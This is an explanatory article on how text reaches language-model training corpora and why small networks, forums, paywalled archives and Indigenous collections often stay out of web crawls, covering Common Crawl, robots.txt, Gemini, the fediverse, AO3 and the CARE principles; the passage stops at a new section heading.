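# What language models do not know because communities stay out of web crawls

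## How does text reach a language model, and where can it drop out?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, its pretraining corpus, before its developer tunes it to behave as an assistant. Developers measure the size of the corpus in tokens. Most of the corpus comes from the web. Programs called crawlers fetch pages by following links, and developers clean those pages and train the model on what remains.

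Some writing is missing from training data because its authors or hosts keep it out. Hobbyists publish over protocols that crawlers cannot read, forums require a login, newspapers charge for access, and many ordinary sites publish a signal opting out of AI training. A model has to learn that material from other sources, if it learns it at all. Other pages are missing for reasons unrelated to anyone's wishes, and telling the two cases apart requires some knowledge of how text gets from the web to a model.

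### The archive behind many models

Common Crawl, a small Californian nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007, maintains the largest free collection of crawled pages. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) draws on interviews with Common Crawl's director and main crawl engineer, and on years of its mailing list. More than 80% of the tokens in the training data for GPT-3, from which the first ChatGPT descended, came from this archive. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation report, which Common Crawl cites on its blog, found that 64% of 47 language models were trained on at least one filtered version of the archive.

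Those figures describe older models. Leading companies now disclose little about their training text, and several run their own crawlers. Common Crawl is still the part of the training text that outsiders can inspect, so most of what anyone knows about how text reaches a model comes from it.

### Finding the page

Suppose that a member of a small forum for harmonium repairers writes 300 words on fixing a leak in the bellows. A crawler can fetch a page only if it already has the address. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, gets addresses from links on pages it fetched earlier and from sitemaps, the lists of their own pages that some sites publish. In *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, a mailing-list thread started by Behrendt (2022), the engineer Sebastian Nagel said that sitemaps supplied addresses from about 12 million domains, while the crawler visited more than 30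 million. If the harmonium forum has no sitemap and no other site links to it, CCBot is unlikely to find it.

Nor does a known address always get a visit. Common Crawl's database of addresses held 25 billion entries in August 2023, according to Baack, and a monthly crawl stops at about three billion pages. To choose among them, the organisation has since 2017 ranked domains by a measure called harmonic centrality. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* gives the formula, which comes to this:

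H(v) = the sum, over every other domain u, of 1/d(u, v)

Here d(u, v) is the number of links in the shortest chain from u to v. A domain that links directly to the forum adds 1 to its score, a domain two links away adds a half, and one three links away adds a third. If the forum's only inbound link comes from a hobbyist's home page, and four other domains link to that home page, the score from these five is 1 + 4/2 = 3. If the single link came instead from a hub that 10,000 domains link to, the same sum would give 5,001. A forum's score therefore depends heavily on which domains link to it, and a community whose members mostly link to one another stays low in the ranking. Common Crawl prefers this measure to PageRank, Google's older one, because spammers find it harder to inflate.

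The score applies to the whole domain and affects both whether CCBot visits and how many pages it takes. Common Crawl then raises the priority of addresses that are new or that CCBot has not visited for a while, and the cut-off changes with the monthly quota. The limits affect even prominent sites. In *Incomplete crawl of a specific website?*, another mailing-list thread, Nagel counted 128,000 addresses from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the December 2019 crawl, about a tenth of what Bing and Google showed. He explained that the project has to cap pages per domain and host.

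The archive is therefore a sample. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, while Common Crawl's map of links from its June, July and August crawls contains 119.7 million domains. The comparison is rough because the map pools three months and includes domains that appear only in links from other pages, but it suggests that a single crawl collects no pages from most known domains.

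Nobody can say what share of the whole web this amounts to. When Allison (2025) asked the mailing list in *CC as % of the web?*, Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh answered that the share was zero "to quite a few decimal places", because servers now generate pages on demand and the web has no fixed size. Rich Skrenta of Common Crawl added that the project would like to crawl deeper, but that aggressive crawling tends to end in "endless pools of unhelpful content".

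Common Crawl's sample appears to favour well-linked domains. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026), by three Common Crawl engineers, fits a statistical model to 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025. The model treats each crawl as a draw from the domains within the crawler's reach, with some domains turning up every time and others coming and going. About 40% of the domains behaved like a permanent core, which the engineers identify with the well-linked part of the web. The rest appeared in some crawls but not others.

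A small forum is most likely in the shell, but the crawl can still reach it. Common Crawl's *Notes from HTTP Workshop Basel and IETF 126 Vienna* (2026) stresses that the archive includes parish councils and personal blogs, and about a third of the pages in the August 2026 crawl came from addresses that CCBot had never visited before. A few pages from a poorly linked site may well appear now and then, but one particular thread about bellows is much less likely to be among them.

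### Asking permission

Before fetching from a site, a well-behaved crawler looks for a file named robots.txt, in which the owner lists what crawlers may fetch. Martijn Koster devised the convention in 1994, and Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, turned it into a formal internet standard. The harmonium forum's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/

User-agent: CCBot
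User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /rules.html
```

- `User-agent: *` opens a group of rules for every crawler that has no group of its own.
- `Disallow: /members/` closes every address on the site that begins with that path. Anything the group does not mention stays open.
- `User-agent: CCBot` and `User-agent: GPTBot` open a group for Common Crawl's crawler and for the one that OpenAI uses to gather training text. From here on these two follow only their own group, so the rule about `/members/` no longer concerns them.
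- `Disallow: /` closes the whole site to both, since every path begins with a slash.
- `Allow: /rules.html` reopens one page. Where two rules apply to the same address, the longer match wins.

The post about bellows, at an address such as `/threads/812`, is now closed to CCBot and GPTBot but open to everyone else. ClaudeBot, which Anthropic uses to gather training text, is still allowed because the owner did not think to name it.

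If a server reports that it has no robots.txt file, a crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the request for the file fails because of a server error, the standard requires the crawler to assume that the whole site is closed, so an unreliable server can keep a forum out of a crawl by accident. The standard also states that robots.txt rules "are not a form of access authorization", and some crawlers ignore them.

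### From page to training text

If the forum has no such refusal, CCBot downloads the page's code as the server first sends it. Many sites send a nearly empty page and then load the text with a script. If the forum's software works this way, the archive gets the nearly empty page without the post. CCBot also cuts off any page after 5 MiB (1 MiB before March 2025), so the archive could miss the end of a very long thread.

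CCBot estimates how often each page changes and returns less and less often to pages that rarely change (Common Crawl, 2026). It may therefore take a long time to collect a reply added to a thread that had been quiet for six years.

Software then extracts the plain text by stripping away menus, layout and code. In the August 2026 crawl, the raw captures took up 84.78 TiB compressed and the extracted text 5.84 TiB. Common Crawl stops there and deliberately leaves judgements about content to its users. Developers then apply filters, in an order that varies. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models (2026)*, a review, puts language identification and the removal of duplicates before quality filtering.

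A language filter estimates how likely a page is to be in the language the developer wants, such as English, and drops pages that score below a threshold. A post full of French and German names for organ stops could score badly. Cruder filters delete pages that contain certain keywords. C4, a widely used filtered version of Common Crawl, excludes every page containing a word from a public list of obscenities, so one swear word could have removed a whole thread from the forum.

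Quality filters exclude text more subtly. A developer picks examples of good writing, trains a small classifier to tell them from random web pages, and keeps the documents that score as most similar to the examples. What gets through therefore depends heavily on which examples the developer picks. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling (2026)*, the builders of DCLM, a well-known open corpus, used synthetic instructions and high-scoring answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. A helpful reply about a leaking bellows might score well against those examples but less well against Wikipedia. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) found that reformatting documents in the style of Wikipedia made FineWeb-Edu, a widely used filter for educational text,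 reverse its decision on about 7% of them, accepting text it had previously rejected.

Removing duplicates loses the least information of these steps. If somebody has copied the post to another site, the software may discard the forum's version and keep the copy, so the advice stays in the corpus without the forum it came from. Finally, the developer mixes the remaining web text with books, code and other sources, often giving some more weight than others, and trains the model on the mixture.

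### Four places where a page can be missing

People often treat four kinds of absence as the same when they find that a chatbot has no information about their site, or when they want it to have none.

A page is absent from search if a search engine does not list it, and from a crawl if the crawler has not stored it. It is absent from the training text if the developer's final corpus does not include it, even if a crawler stored it. It is absent from retrieval if a model cannot fetch it when a user asks a question.

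Under the sample file above, the post about bellows can appear in Google and still be missing from Common Crawl. It may still be in some model's training text through ClaudeBot, a copy on another site, or a capture made before the owner wrote the file. Search Engine Roundtable's *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a block on ClaudeBot signals that the site's *future* material should be excluded from training. A model trained on none of these versions could still fetch the thread on request and quote from it.

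The large developers now run separate robots for these purposes. OpenAI lets a site admit OAI-SearchBot, for search results, while refusing GPTBot. Anthropic has one robot for training, one for search and one for pages that users ask about. Retrieval is the hardest of the three to control with robots.txt. PPC Land reported in *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* that in December 2025 OpenAI removed wording that said its user-triggered fetcher followed the file.

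Common Crawl does not let site owners choose separately between training and search, because it cannot know what others will do with its archive. *Balancing Discovery and Privacy* (Xue, 2024) warned site owners that blocking its crawler, CCBot, also removes them from search tools built on the same data. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft standard, would let owners attach separate preferences about training and search to the text itself. The working group has not yet agreed on the draft, which leaves recipients to decide whether to comply. Its definition of search excludes generated summaries, and its definition of training covers only changes to a model's learned parameters, so neither seems to cover fetching a page to write an answer.

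### Five kinds of absence

Communities and publishers have four main ways to keep text from crawlers. Text can also be missing from a model's training because the developer chose to filter it out, which looks similar from outside.

| Kind of absence | What happens to the crawler | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported protocol | It cannot open the address, because it fetches only ordinary web pages | The community that publishes there |
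| Login | It gets a sign-in page instead of the text | The site or its members |
| Published refusal | It finds a rule against it and, if it complies, leaves | The site, or a platform or host acting for it |
| Paywall | It gets an excerpt or nothing | The publisher |
| Filter after collection | It fetches the page normally, and the text disappears later | The model's developer |

These barriers sometimes overlap. A paywall is usually a login that requires payment, but a developer can buy access to text that is for sale, while a members-only forum may have nobody authorised to sell it. Many sites combine a refusal with another barrier.

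Filtering can remove text that nobody withheld, and it can remove much more from some groups than from others. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites that had a page describing their creators, and ran ten published filters over one other page from each. One filter was a set of simple rules about length, repetition and symbols that DeepMind had written for its model Gopher. It removed 19% of the pages from sites about law and 47% of those from a cluster about women's fashion. It also removed 16% of pages by counsellors and 42% of those by jewellery designers. Differences between regions were smaller, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia. The sample leaves out sites that do not describe their creators, and three quarters of it belongs to organisations, so the rates may not hold for forums.

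A developer can recover text lost to filtering by changing the filter, because the pages are still in the archive, but this doesn't work for text that a crawler never fetched. Paris and colleagues point out that this limit applies to every corpus built on Common Crawl.

The harmonium forum could also be missing because CCBot ranked it low and used its quota on other sites, a reason the table doesn't cover. In that case, nobody withheld the text or threw it out. Small, inward-looking communities are poorly linked, and some are also deliberately closed, so a gap in the archive is weak evidence of a refusal until somebody has checked the site's robots.txt and tried to read the page without an account.

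## Which small networks and forums stay out of the crawl?

Small networks keep text from crawlers in several ways. The Gemini protocol, which is unrelated to Google's model of the same name, delivers pages in a way that ordinary crawlers do not support. Fediverse servers publish ordinary web pages but let users object to indexing. Discord and WeChat groups require an account. The best-known fan-fiction archive asks Common Crawl not to crawl it but leaves most of its stories open to any reader.

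### How a Gemini page reaches a reader

A group of hobbyists launched Gemini in 2019 as a much simpler alternative to the web. They call a site a capsule and a blog a gemlog. To read either, a person needs a special program in place of a web browser. The specification of the Gemini protocol describes a very short exchange:

1. The reader's program opens an encrypted connection to the server on port 1965, a number that commemorates the first crewed flight of NASA's Gemini programme.
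2. It sends one line containing the full address of the page, in at most 1,024 bytes. It does not send the program's name, a cookie or the page the reader came from.
3. The server answers with a two-digit code. `20 text/gemini` means that a page follows, `51` that no such page exists, and `60` that the reader must present a certificate, which works much like a login.
4. The server sends the page and closes the connection.

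CCBot can't fetch Gemini pages because it fetches only web addresses, and Gemini addresses begin with `gemini://`. Common tools don't help much either. In February 2026, a volunteer on the mailing list of curl, a standard program for fetching files over many protocols, was still offering to continue the work on Gemini support (curl, 2026).

Text on the Gemini protocol would be easy and inexpensive for a company to collect. The protocol's designers wanted a programmer to be able to write a working client in a day or two, and hobbyists have built several crawlers for it. Large crawls leave Gemini out mainly because the people who run them have had little reason to include it.

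### Gemini's own rules for robots

Gemini has its own version of robots.txt. On the web, a site owner can name a crawler such as GPTBot because the crawler identifies itself when it asks for a page. Gemini programs send no such name, so an owner cannot easily find out which robots have visited or why. *robots.txt for Gemini* therefore sorts robots by purpose, and asks each to obey the rules for its own category:

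- `archiver` covers robots that build public, long-term archives.
- `indexer` covers robots that build search engines.
- `researcher` covers robots that gather statistics about the network without republishing, linking to or making searchable anything they fetch.
- `webproxy` covers services that convert Gemini pages into web pages for people with ordinary browsers.

A robot that fits more than one category should follow the strictest combination of rules. None of the categories describes collecting text to train a model, so an owner who welcomes search but objects to training would have to use a general rule for all robots. As on the web, compliance is voluntary, and the document advises owners to be ready to block badly behaved robots with a firewall.

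### How much text is on Gemini?

The best count comes from Lupa, a crawler that the French network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer built to survey the network. *Counting Capsules* (spool-five, 2026) reports that Lupa listed 3,273 active capsules at the end of January 2026. In *Gemini Protocol Statistics and Current State Analysis (January 2026)*, rickcarlino (2026) quotes Lupa's figures of 646,369 known addresses, 560,646 of which it had checked successfully.

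Lupa counts a capsule as working if it has connected to the capsule within the past 31 days. It finds new capsules by following links, so it misses any that no known capsule links to (Bortzmeyer, 2020, *Developing and running an Internet crawler*). It also obeys robots.txt and limits how much it takes from each capsule. The true total is therefore higher, though probably not by much. Boone (2026) gives a figure of at least six thousand capsules in *The Gemini Protocol in 2026*, but notes in *The “small web” is bigger than you might think* that many of them seem to be defunct.

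Growth has slowed. The network gained about 90 active capsules a month in 2021 and about 25 a month in 2025, by spool-five's calculation.

Nobody publishes a token count for the Gemini network, so this estimate is rough. AuraGem, a Gemini search engine, put all the text on the network at no more than 5 GB, on a page captured in May 2024. If it has since grown to 8 GB, which is a generous assumption, it would hold about 2 billion tokens, since English text takes up about four bytes per token. Meta reported training its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens. The whole of Gemini would add about one token for every 7,500 in a corpus of that size.

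Gemini's size overstates how much new text it holds, because some of that text is already on the web. When Bortzmeyer surveyed the network in 2020, the largest capsule, as Gemini sites are called, consisted mostly of old files, some of which had circulated decades earlier on the discussion system Usenet. The second largest was Bortzmeyer's own, which held a mirror of internet standards. The amount of missing text can therefore hardly matter to a model. If Gemini's absence weakens a model, it must be because some of the writing there has no equivalent elsewhere.

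### What the capsules contain, and how some of it gets out

Lupa and similar crawlers record addresses, hosts and file types. No survey appears to have sorted the pages by subject, so the only evidence about their content comes from regular readers.

Boone describes almost everything on Gemini as "the work of nerds", including the parts that aren't technical. In an earlier guide, *Small web, IndieWeb, Gemini… A guide to the retro-web*, Boone complained that much of the writing was about Gemini itself, because it was the one subject certain to interest everybody there. On the shared hosting services, spool-five looked through capsules and found a fairly even mix of abandoned pages and "really fascinating journals and reflections". Gemini also has some specialist material. One full-time gemcutter wants to put as much as possible about the craft there, and has been sending old texts to the Internet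 Archive, a nonprofit digital library, but complains that they are hard to search because the software that turns scans into text works poorly on old documents.

Personal journals and first-hand notes on obscure hobbies are probably the most likely places to find knowledge that is scarce elsewhere, but they come from a narrow group of people. To keep large hosts from distorting the results, spool-five counted each hosting service once, and found 62% of the remaining locations in Europe, 33% in the Americas and 0.5% in Africa. These are the locations of servers, not writers, but they give little reason to expect Gemini to fill the web's geographical gaps.

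Gemini pages also reach the ordinary web in at least four ways. A proxy can display a capsule at a normal web address, where CCBot could collect it if the proxy's own robots.txt allowed that. Some hosts also serve their members' pages as websites, including flounder.online, which hosts a third of all active capsules. Some authors publish in both places by hand. Boone has been converting articles from an existing website for Gemini, and keeps only a few new pieces off the web, because they are unrelated to work or unsuitable for it. Finally, *Mozz Gemini Crawl 2020* (Mozz, 2020) contains three crawls of the network, the last of which covered 314 domains, and anyone can download them from the Internet Archive.

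Gemini's reputation as a hidden network is therefore only partly deserved. A page is most likely to be missing from training text if its author hosts it independently, publishes it nowhere else and excludes proxies.

Most hobbyist writing was never on Gemini. Boone checked the search engine Kagi's list of small, non-commercial websites and found about 32,000 entries, about 9,000 of which published at least monthly. These are ordinary sites that a crawler can open, but many may rank too low in Common Crawl's selection to be visited regularly.

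### Gopher

Gopher is the older protocol that inspired Gemini. It dates from the early 1990s and presents files through nested menus, usually without encryption. Major browsers have dropped it, and CCBot can't open its addresses either.

Gopher has fewer servers than Gemini but more entries. *The Internet Almost Became a Menu* (huizhou92, 2026) reports that Veronica-2, the main Gopher index, listed 357 servers and 5.5 million entries in August 2026. One Polish server accounts for more than two million of these entries, so the total is a poor guide to how much people are writing. The number of servers has gone up and down in recent years without much of a trend. *State Of Gopher* (Lohmann, 2023) counted 133 in 2017, 395 in 2020 and 319 in 2023.

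Gopher pages have long been readable on the web through proxies, but huizhou92 reports that traffic from AI crawlers is now pushing operators to close them. If this continues, newer Gopher writing will be harder to collect than older work. In *now on gopher*, Pot (2026) describes most Gopher sites as personal spaces that resemble early home pages. As with Gemini, nobody seems to have surveyed what they contain.

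### One post on many fediverse servers

The fediverse is a much larger network of independently run social servers, called instances, that exchange posts. Its most widely used software is Mastodon, which resembles Twitter. *Fedivertex* (Damie and Cyffers, 2025) lists figures for seven kinds of fediverse software in May 2025 that add up to about 13,600 instances and 10.4 million accounts.

Suppose the harmonium repairer from the forum posts the advice about bellows on a small Mastodon instance and has followers on 40 others. The home instance stores the post and sends it to those 40, which keep copies so that their users can see it. If a follower shares the post, it is also sent to instances where that person has followers. Each instance has its own administrator, software and robots.txt. A rule against CCBot on the home instance covers only addresses on that instance. The software on each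 of the other instances determines whether its copy appears on a public page.

Deleting posts has the same weakness. The Nexus of Privacy's *Mastodon privacy* warned that search engines could still find copies on other instances.

The people who run instances can restrict where posts go. They can cut off another instance, which users call defederating, or connect only with instances on an approved list. Neither measure removes copies already sent to other instances.

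### Settings that ask crawlers to stay away

Mastodon's developers have tried to let each account set its own search preference. *FEP-5feb*, a proposal for software across the fediverse, adds a field named `indexable` to the account. If the field is false, other instances must keep that person's public posts out of general search. If the field is missing, they should treat it as false.

Participants disagreed about that default. One pointed out that people on Lemmy, a fediverse counterpart to Reddit, assume that everything is public, and that developers were working to make it more visible on Google. Mastodon's side replied that it had deliberately limited search since 2017, and that many of its users had posted on that understanding. A different default would have made their old posts searchable without their agreement. Another participant wanted a missing value to count as no answer, arguing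 that the setting should express the user's wishes and not Mastodon's philosophy.

The participants disagreed about what to assume when someone states no preference, a question that also arises with robots.txt. A website without a robots.txt file is open to every crawler, whereas under the fediverse proposal an account with no stated preference is closed to search.

The setting applies to search and doesn't mention training, and it can't stop anyone who ignores it. Mastodon uses a separate setting for the instruction it puts on web pages to keep search engines away. For this reason, one participant in the discussion found that Google was still listing their account's pages even though the account was marked as not indexable.

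In version 4.0, Mastodon applied the page instruction based only on the preference of the person who started a thread, so replies from accounts that had opted out could still appear in search results. The Nexus of Privacy tested this by searching for words from one such reply in someone else's thread, and the search found it. Any crawler that relied on the instruction would miss the opt-out in the same way.

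Some users write the hashtag #NOBOT in their profile instead. Damie and Cyffers, who mapped connections between instances for a research dataset, treated the tag as an informal rule against bots and skipped anyone who used it. They also obeyed robots.txt and did not create accounts to see more. General web crawlers check robots.txt, but their operators have no reason to make them search profiles for a hashtag before collecting posts, so the tag probably protects people only from those who know the network's customs.

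### Mastodon's terms against training

According to Neowin's *Mastodon updates terms of service to ban AI model training*, Mastodon announced terms of service in June 2025 that prohibited scraping for unauthorised purposes such as archiving or training large language models. The terms were due to take effect on 1 July and made exceptions for ordinary search engines, browsers and people reading posts.

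The terms applied to mastodon.social, the large instance that Mastodon runs itself. Users elsewhere would get the same protection only if their administrators adopted similar terms, and many may not. Hwang, Nanayakkara and Shvartzshnaider (2025), in *Trust and Friction*, checked 803 instances and found that 82% used the privacy policy that Mastodon generates automatically. A privacy policy differs from terms of service, but the figure suggests that few volunteer administrators write their own legal documents.

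Such terms do not physically stop a crawler, and a leaked list of sites attributed to Meta reportedly includes fediverse servers.

### How users expect their posts to travel

Hwang and colleagues also interviewed 23 fediverse users between October 2023 and March 2024. Fourteen ran an instance and nine were ordinary members, and the interviews averaged 77.5 minutes. The interviewer described ways information might be shared, such as an instance collecting addresses for moderation, and asked how acceptable each was and why. The study uses a theory called contextual integrity, under which sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting where a person disclosed it. Under this theory, the author of a public post can still have good reason to object to where it ends up.

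Users on instances for academics and technology workers generally wanted their posts to reach as many relevant people as possible, while some other communities, including personal and queer ones, wanted to keep their audience small. A rule that treated the whole fediverse as closed, or every public post as free to use, would therefore go against what one of these groups wanted.

Users' expectations of privacy also failed for technical reasons. One user of Friendica, an alternative to Facebook, shared a post that its author had marked as private on Mastodon. Friendica did not recognise the privacy setting, and neither person knew this could happen until the author complained. Another user compared privacy settings to a stop sign rather than a wall.

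Interviewees disagreed about Threads, a social network owned by Meta that was starting to connect to the fediverse. One administrator blocked it in advance to keep a corporation from collecting the community's posts. Another thought the posts could still reach Threads through an instance that stayed connected to it. The second view describes more accurately how copies spread, although blocking Threads does close the most direct route.

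The study is limited evidence about AI because it dealt with privacy in general, and its sample was small and not meant to be representative. All but one of the participants lived in North America or Europe. Most had technical backgrounds, so they probably understood the system better than most users do. This suggests that misunderstandings about where posts go are more common than the interviews show.

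It is uncertain what the fediverse contains that the rest of the web lacks. The instances in the study served queer communities, role-players, writers and academics, among others, so one likely candidate is everyday discussion within groups that avoid large platforms. Another is material in particular languages, since Damie and Cyffers found a distinct French-speaking community on PeerTube, a video service, and a mainly Japanese one on Misskey, a microblogging platform. They mapped links and languages but did not store any posts, so their data can't show whether the subjects of those conversations are scarce elsewhere.

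### Closed chat

Closed chat groups are even harder to study. Discord, a chat service, organises conversations into communities called servers. Reading a server requires an account and often an invitation, and a crawler that follows a link to one gets only the invitation page. WeChat, the dominant messaging app in China, keeps group conversations inside the app and limits each group to 500 members. Telegram's public channels have web previews that a crawler can read, but its private groups do not.

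Much of what people write in these places is practical and recent. Software projects and people who modify games use Discord to answer questions that people would once have asked on a public forum, and migrants use WeChat groups for advice about housing, paperwork and local services. Unlike forum answers, which stay at a fixed address for years, chat answers scroll out of view even for members. Some of this knowledge probably never gets written down anywhere else.

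In 2025 a team in Brazil released about two billion messages from 3,167 servers in Discord's public directory. No comparable sample exists for invitation-only servers or WeChat groups, and outsiders cannot count them reliably. Nobody knows how much of their content repeats the open web, so claims that the internet's expertise has moved to Discord are guesses about how much has moved.

A group can be closed to crawlers without meaning to refuse AI. Gamers may choose Discord because it is free and convenient and their friends already use it. The login then keeps crawlers out, even if nobody in the group has thought about them.

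### Fan fiction

The Archive of Our Own, or AO3, is a volunteer-run library of stories that fans write about existing books, films and other works. In May 2023 its nonprofit parent, the Organization for Transformative Works, told users that it had asked Common Crawl in December 2022 to stop collecting from the site, after learning that people were using Common Crawl's data to train systems such as ChatGPT. The request is a rule in the site's robots.txt file disallowing CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. It did not affect pages that Common Crawl had already collected, and the organisation recommended that worried authors restrict their stories to registered users.

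In spring 2025 a user of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, copied about 12.6 million AO3 works and uploaded them there. The organisation sent a copyright complaint and Hugging Face disabled the dataset, but the uploader disputed the complaint and tried to publish the collection elsewhere. The request in AO3's robots.txt did not bind this user and did not stop the copying. Restricting a work to registered users was enough to keep it out of the dataset, even though accounts are free.

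AO3 is much easier to survey than a chat group, because authors label each story with its characters, relationships and potentially distressing content, and volunteers link labels that mean the same thing. The archive offers long amateur fiction, including stories about same-sex relationships and minor characters whom published books ignore, and a detailed vocabulary for warning readers about a story's contents, but few facts that are unavailable elsewhere. A model trained without it might summarize a novel's plot accurately but have little information about how fans have interpreted and reworked the novel.

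### The reasons members give

People on Gemini and Gopher mostly talk about commerce and surveillance. The Gemini protocol's official FAQ emphasises reading without advertisements or tracking, and describes the network as "an entirely non-commercial part of the internet". The designers made the protocol hard to extend so that nobody could add advertising or tracking later. Boone recalls that academics and enthusiasts built the early web, and resents companies taking it over to sell things. Pot values Gopher as a respite from tracking, advertising and corporate interests, and also from AI.

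Most of these complaints predate the dispute over training data. The Gemini protocol appeared more than three years before ChatGPT, and its founders were trying to protect readers from websites. Some members now object to AI as well, but the protocol's absence from training text is mostly a side effect of that earlier goal.

Safety is a more prominent concern on the fediverse. The Nexus of Privacy explains that harassers use search engines to look up people they already target and to find new targets by searching for particular words. One administrator told Hwang and colleagues that queer members feared being harassed, being outed and having their personal details published. This concern applies most directly to search. It would also apply to a chatbot that could retrieve an old post and connect it to a name, and less clearly to a model trained on the post once among trillions of tokens.

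Other fediverse users want to control the context in which their posts are used, and would object even if nobody came to harm. In the discussion of `indexable`, one participant argued that people share posts with particular groups in mind and may reasonably expect others not to build new databases from them. Several people interviewed by Hwang and colleagues trusted their instance because a volunteer ran it without a profit motive. They accepted that the volunteer could read their private messages, but objected to a company gathering posts that were already public. These views are consistent if they care about who uses the text and for what purpose.

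Fan-fiction writers combine these motives. They generally write for other fans without pay, and many resent a company profiting from the result. Many also use pseudonyms and would not want an employer or relative to connect them with their stories. There is no comparable record of why closed chat groups stay out of the crawl, and the reasons probably differ a great deal between a support group for abuse survivors and a server about a video game.

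## Which archives are closed by payment, custom or overload?

Publishers, broadcasters and libraries hold far more text than the small networks do, and crawlers also miss much of it. Some of it costs money to read. Indigenous communities hold other material under their own rules about who may use it. Many museums and research libraries now block crawlers from their open collections because the traffic was knocking their servers offline.

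### What a paywall leaves visible

Suppose an acoustics journal publishes a paper on why the brass reeds in harmoniums crack. The abstract, which is free to readers and open to CCBot, reports that a heat treatment doubled the life of the reeds. The temperature, the number of reeds tested and the alloys on which the treatment failed appear only in the full paper, which the publisher sells for $40. A model trained on the abstract could repeat the finding, but it couldn't give a repairer the details needed to carry out the treatment or judge the evidence for it.

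Other paid archives divide their contents in a similar way:

| Archive | Usually free | Usually paid |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarly journal | Title, authors, abstract, often the reference list | Methods, full results, limitations |
| Newspaper | Headline and opening paragraphs | The rest of the report, and scanned back issues from before the web |
| Legal database | Many statutes and court opinions, which other sites publish free | Editors' summaries, commentaries and practice guides |
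| Technical standard | Scope and definitions | The requirements and test procedures |

Abstracts can also mislead. In 2010 Isabelle Boutron and colleagues examined 72 medical trials whose main result was not statistically significant. In 58% of them, the abstract's conclusion made the treatment sound better than the result justified. The full paper's conclusion did the same in 50%, but a reader of the full paper can check it against the numbers.

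The most careful estimate of how much research is closed dates from 2018, when Heather Piwowar and colleagues used software to look for free, legal copies of 100,000 randomly chosen journal articles. They found copies of 28%, which leaves about 72% closed. Newer work was more open, with free copies of 45% of the articles from 2015. In 2019, members of the same team projected that 44% of all articles would be free by 2025. If they were right, more than half of the journal literature is still behind a paywall.

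Crawlers may be barred from articles that people can read for free. The largest group of free articles in the 2018 sample had no open licence. Their publishers let people read them on their sites but could stop at any time. PubMed Central, the US government's free library of biomedical papers, lets anyone read millions of articles but permits bulk downloading of only some.

The findings in a closed paper may still be available elsewhere, because authors often repeat them in preprints, theses, reviews and textbooks. The headline result is more likely to appear in these than the details of the method. Still, excluding major biomedical publishers from training text has lowered models' scores in biomedicine.

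Publishers built paywalls to charge readers long before language models existed, so at first paywalls kept text out of AI training by accident. Many publishers now also block AI companies deliberately. Reuters and Time block AI bots by default and let in only the crawlers they have approved, Southern reported in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (2026). Few of these publishers object to training itself. According to a summary of The Conversation's *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI crawling* (2026), they want to sell their back catalogues to technology companies, and some have already signed licensing deals.

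### Knowledge held under community authority

Some archives close material because custom restricts who may see it. Among the Warumungu people of central Australia, some recordings are only for women or only for men, and relatives may not want photographs of a dead person shown. Mukurtu, an archive program that researchers developed with the Warumungu, gives each member a profile and shows them only the items that custom allows them to see. Outsiders and crawlers can see only what the community has made public.

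Some Pueblo communities in New Mexico go further and restrict writing in their own languages, sometimes even dictionaries, so that outsiders cannot learn from it.

The best-known statement of such claims is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. Research funders already had a set of guidelines called FAIR, which ask scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR says little about who gains from the sharing or who had the right to agree to it. CARE adds four principles:

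- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
- **Authority to control:** they should decide how others collect, use and share it.
- **Responsibility:** anyone working with the data should show how the work supports the community, and should help it build its own skills and infrastructure.
- **Ethics:** the rights and wellbeing of Indigenous peoples should come first at every stage, including in future uses.

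The CARE principles reach much further than copyright because they cover data about a people as well as data the people produced. An anthropologist's notes from 1910 on a healing plant may be out of copyright, but under CARE the community that supplied the knowledge would still have a say in whether a company trains on the notes. The principles have no legal force of their own, however, and a crawler that finds the notes on an ordinary website will collect them.

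Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted software that could transcribe its archive of interviews with elders. Such software learns from recordings paired with text, so in 2018 the broadcaster asked people to read sentences aloud on a website. About 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech in ten days.

Lionbridge, an American company that supplies data to technology firms, then offered to pay for recordings. Te Hiku declined. It also decided against releasing the collection under an open licence, which would have let any company use it without asking.

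The station's leaders gave a historical reason. New Zealand's schools had once beaten children for speaking Māori, and the leaders did not want foreign companies to sell the language back to those children's descendants as a service. They also argued that open data mostly helps people who already have the money and computers to exploit it, which few Māori organisations have. The volunteers had given their voices to help the language survive and trusted the station to look after them.

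Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, treats the station as the data's guardian, not its owner. Anyone who wants to use the data has to ask permission, and the benefits should return to the people it came from.

Te Hiku's refusal is aimed at AI training, because the outside company wanted the recordings as training data. Te Hiku objects to outsiders controlling the data, not to the technology itself, and it used the recordings to build its own speech recognition.

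A text model would probably learn little from the 300 hours, because the volunteers read prepared sentences aloud. But the interviews with elders may well contain history and usage that nobody has written down. No one appears to have counted how much material communities around the world hold under rules like these.

### Languages with little text online

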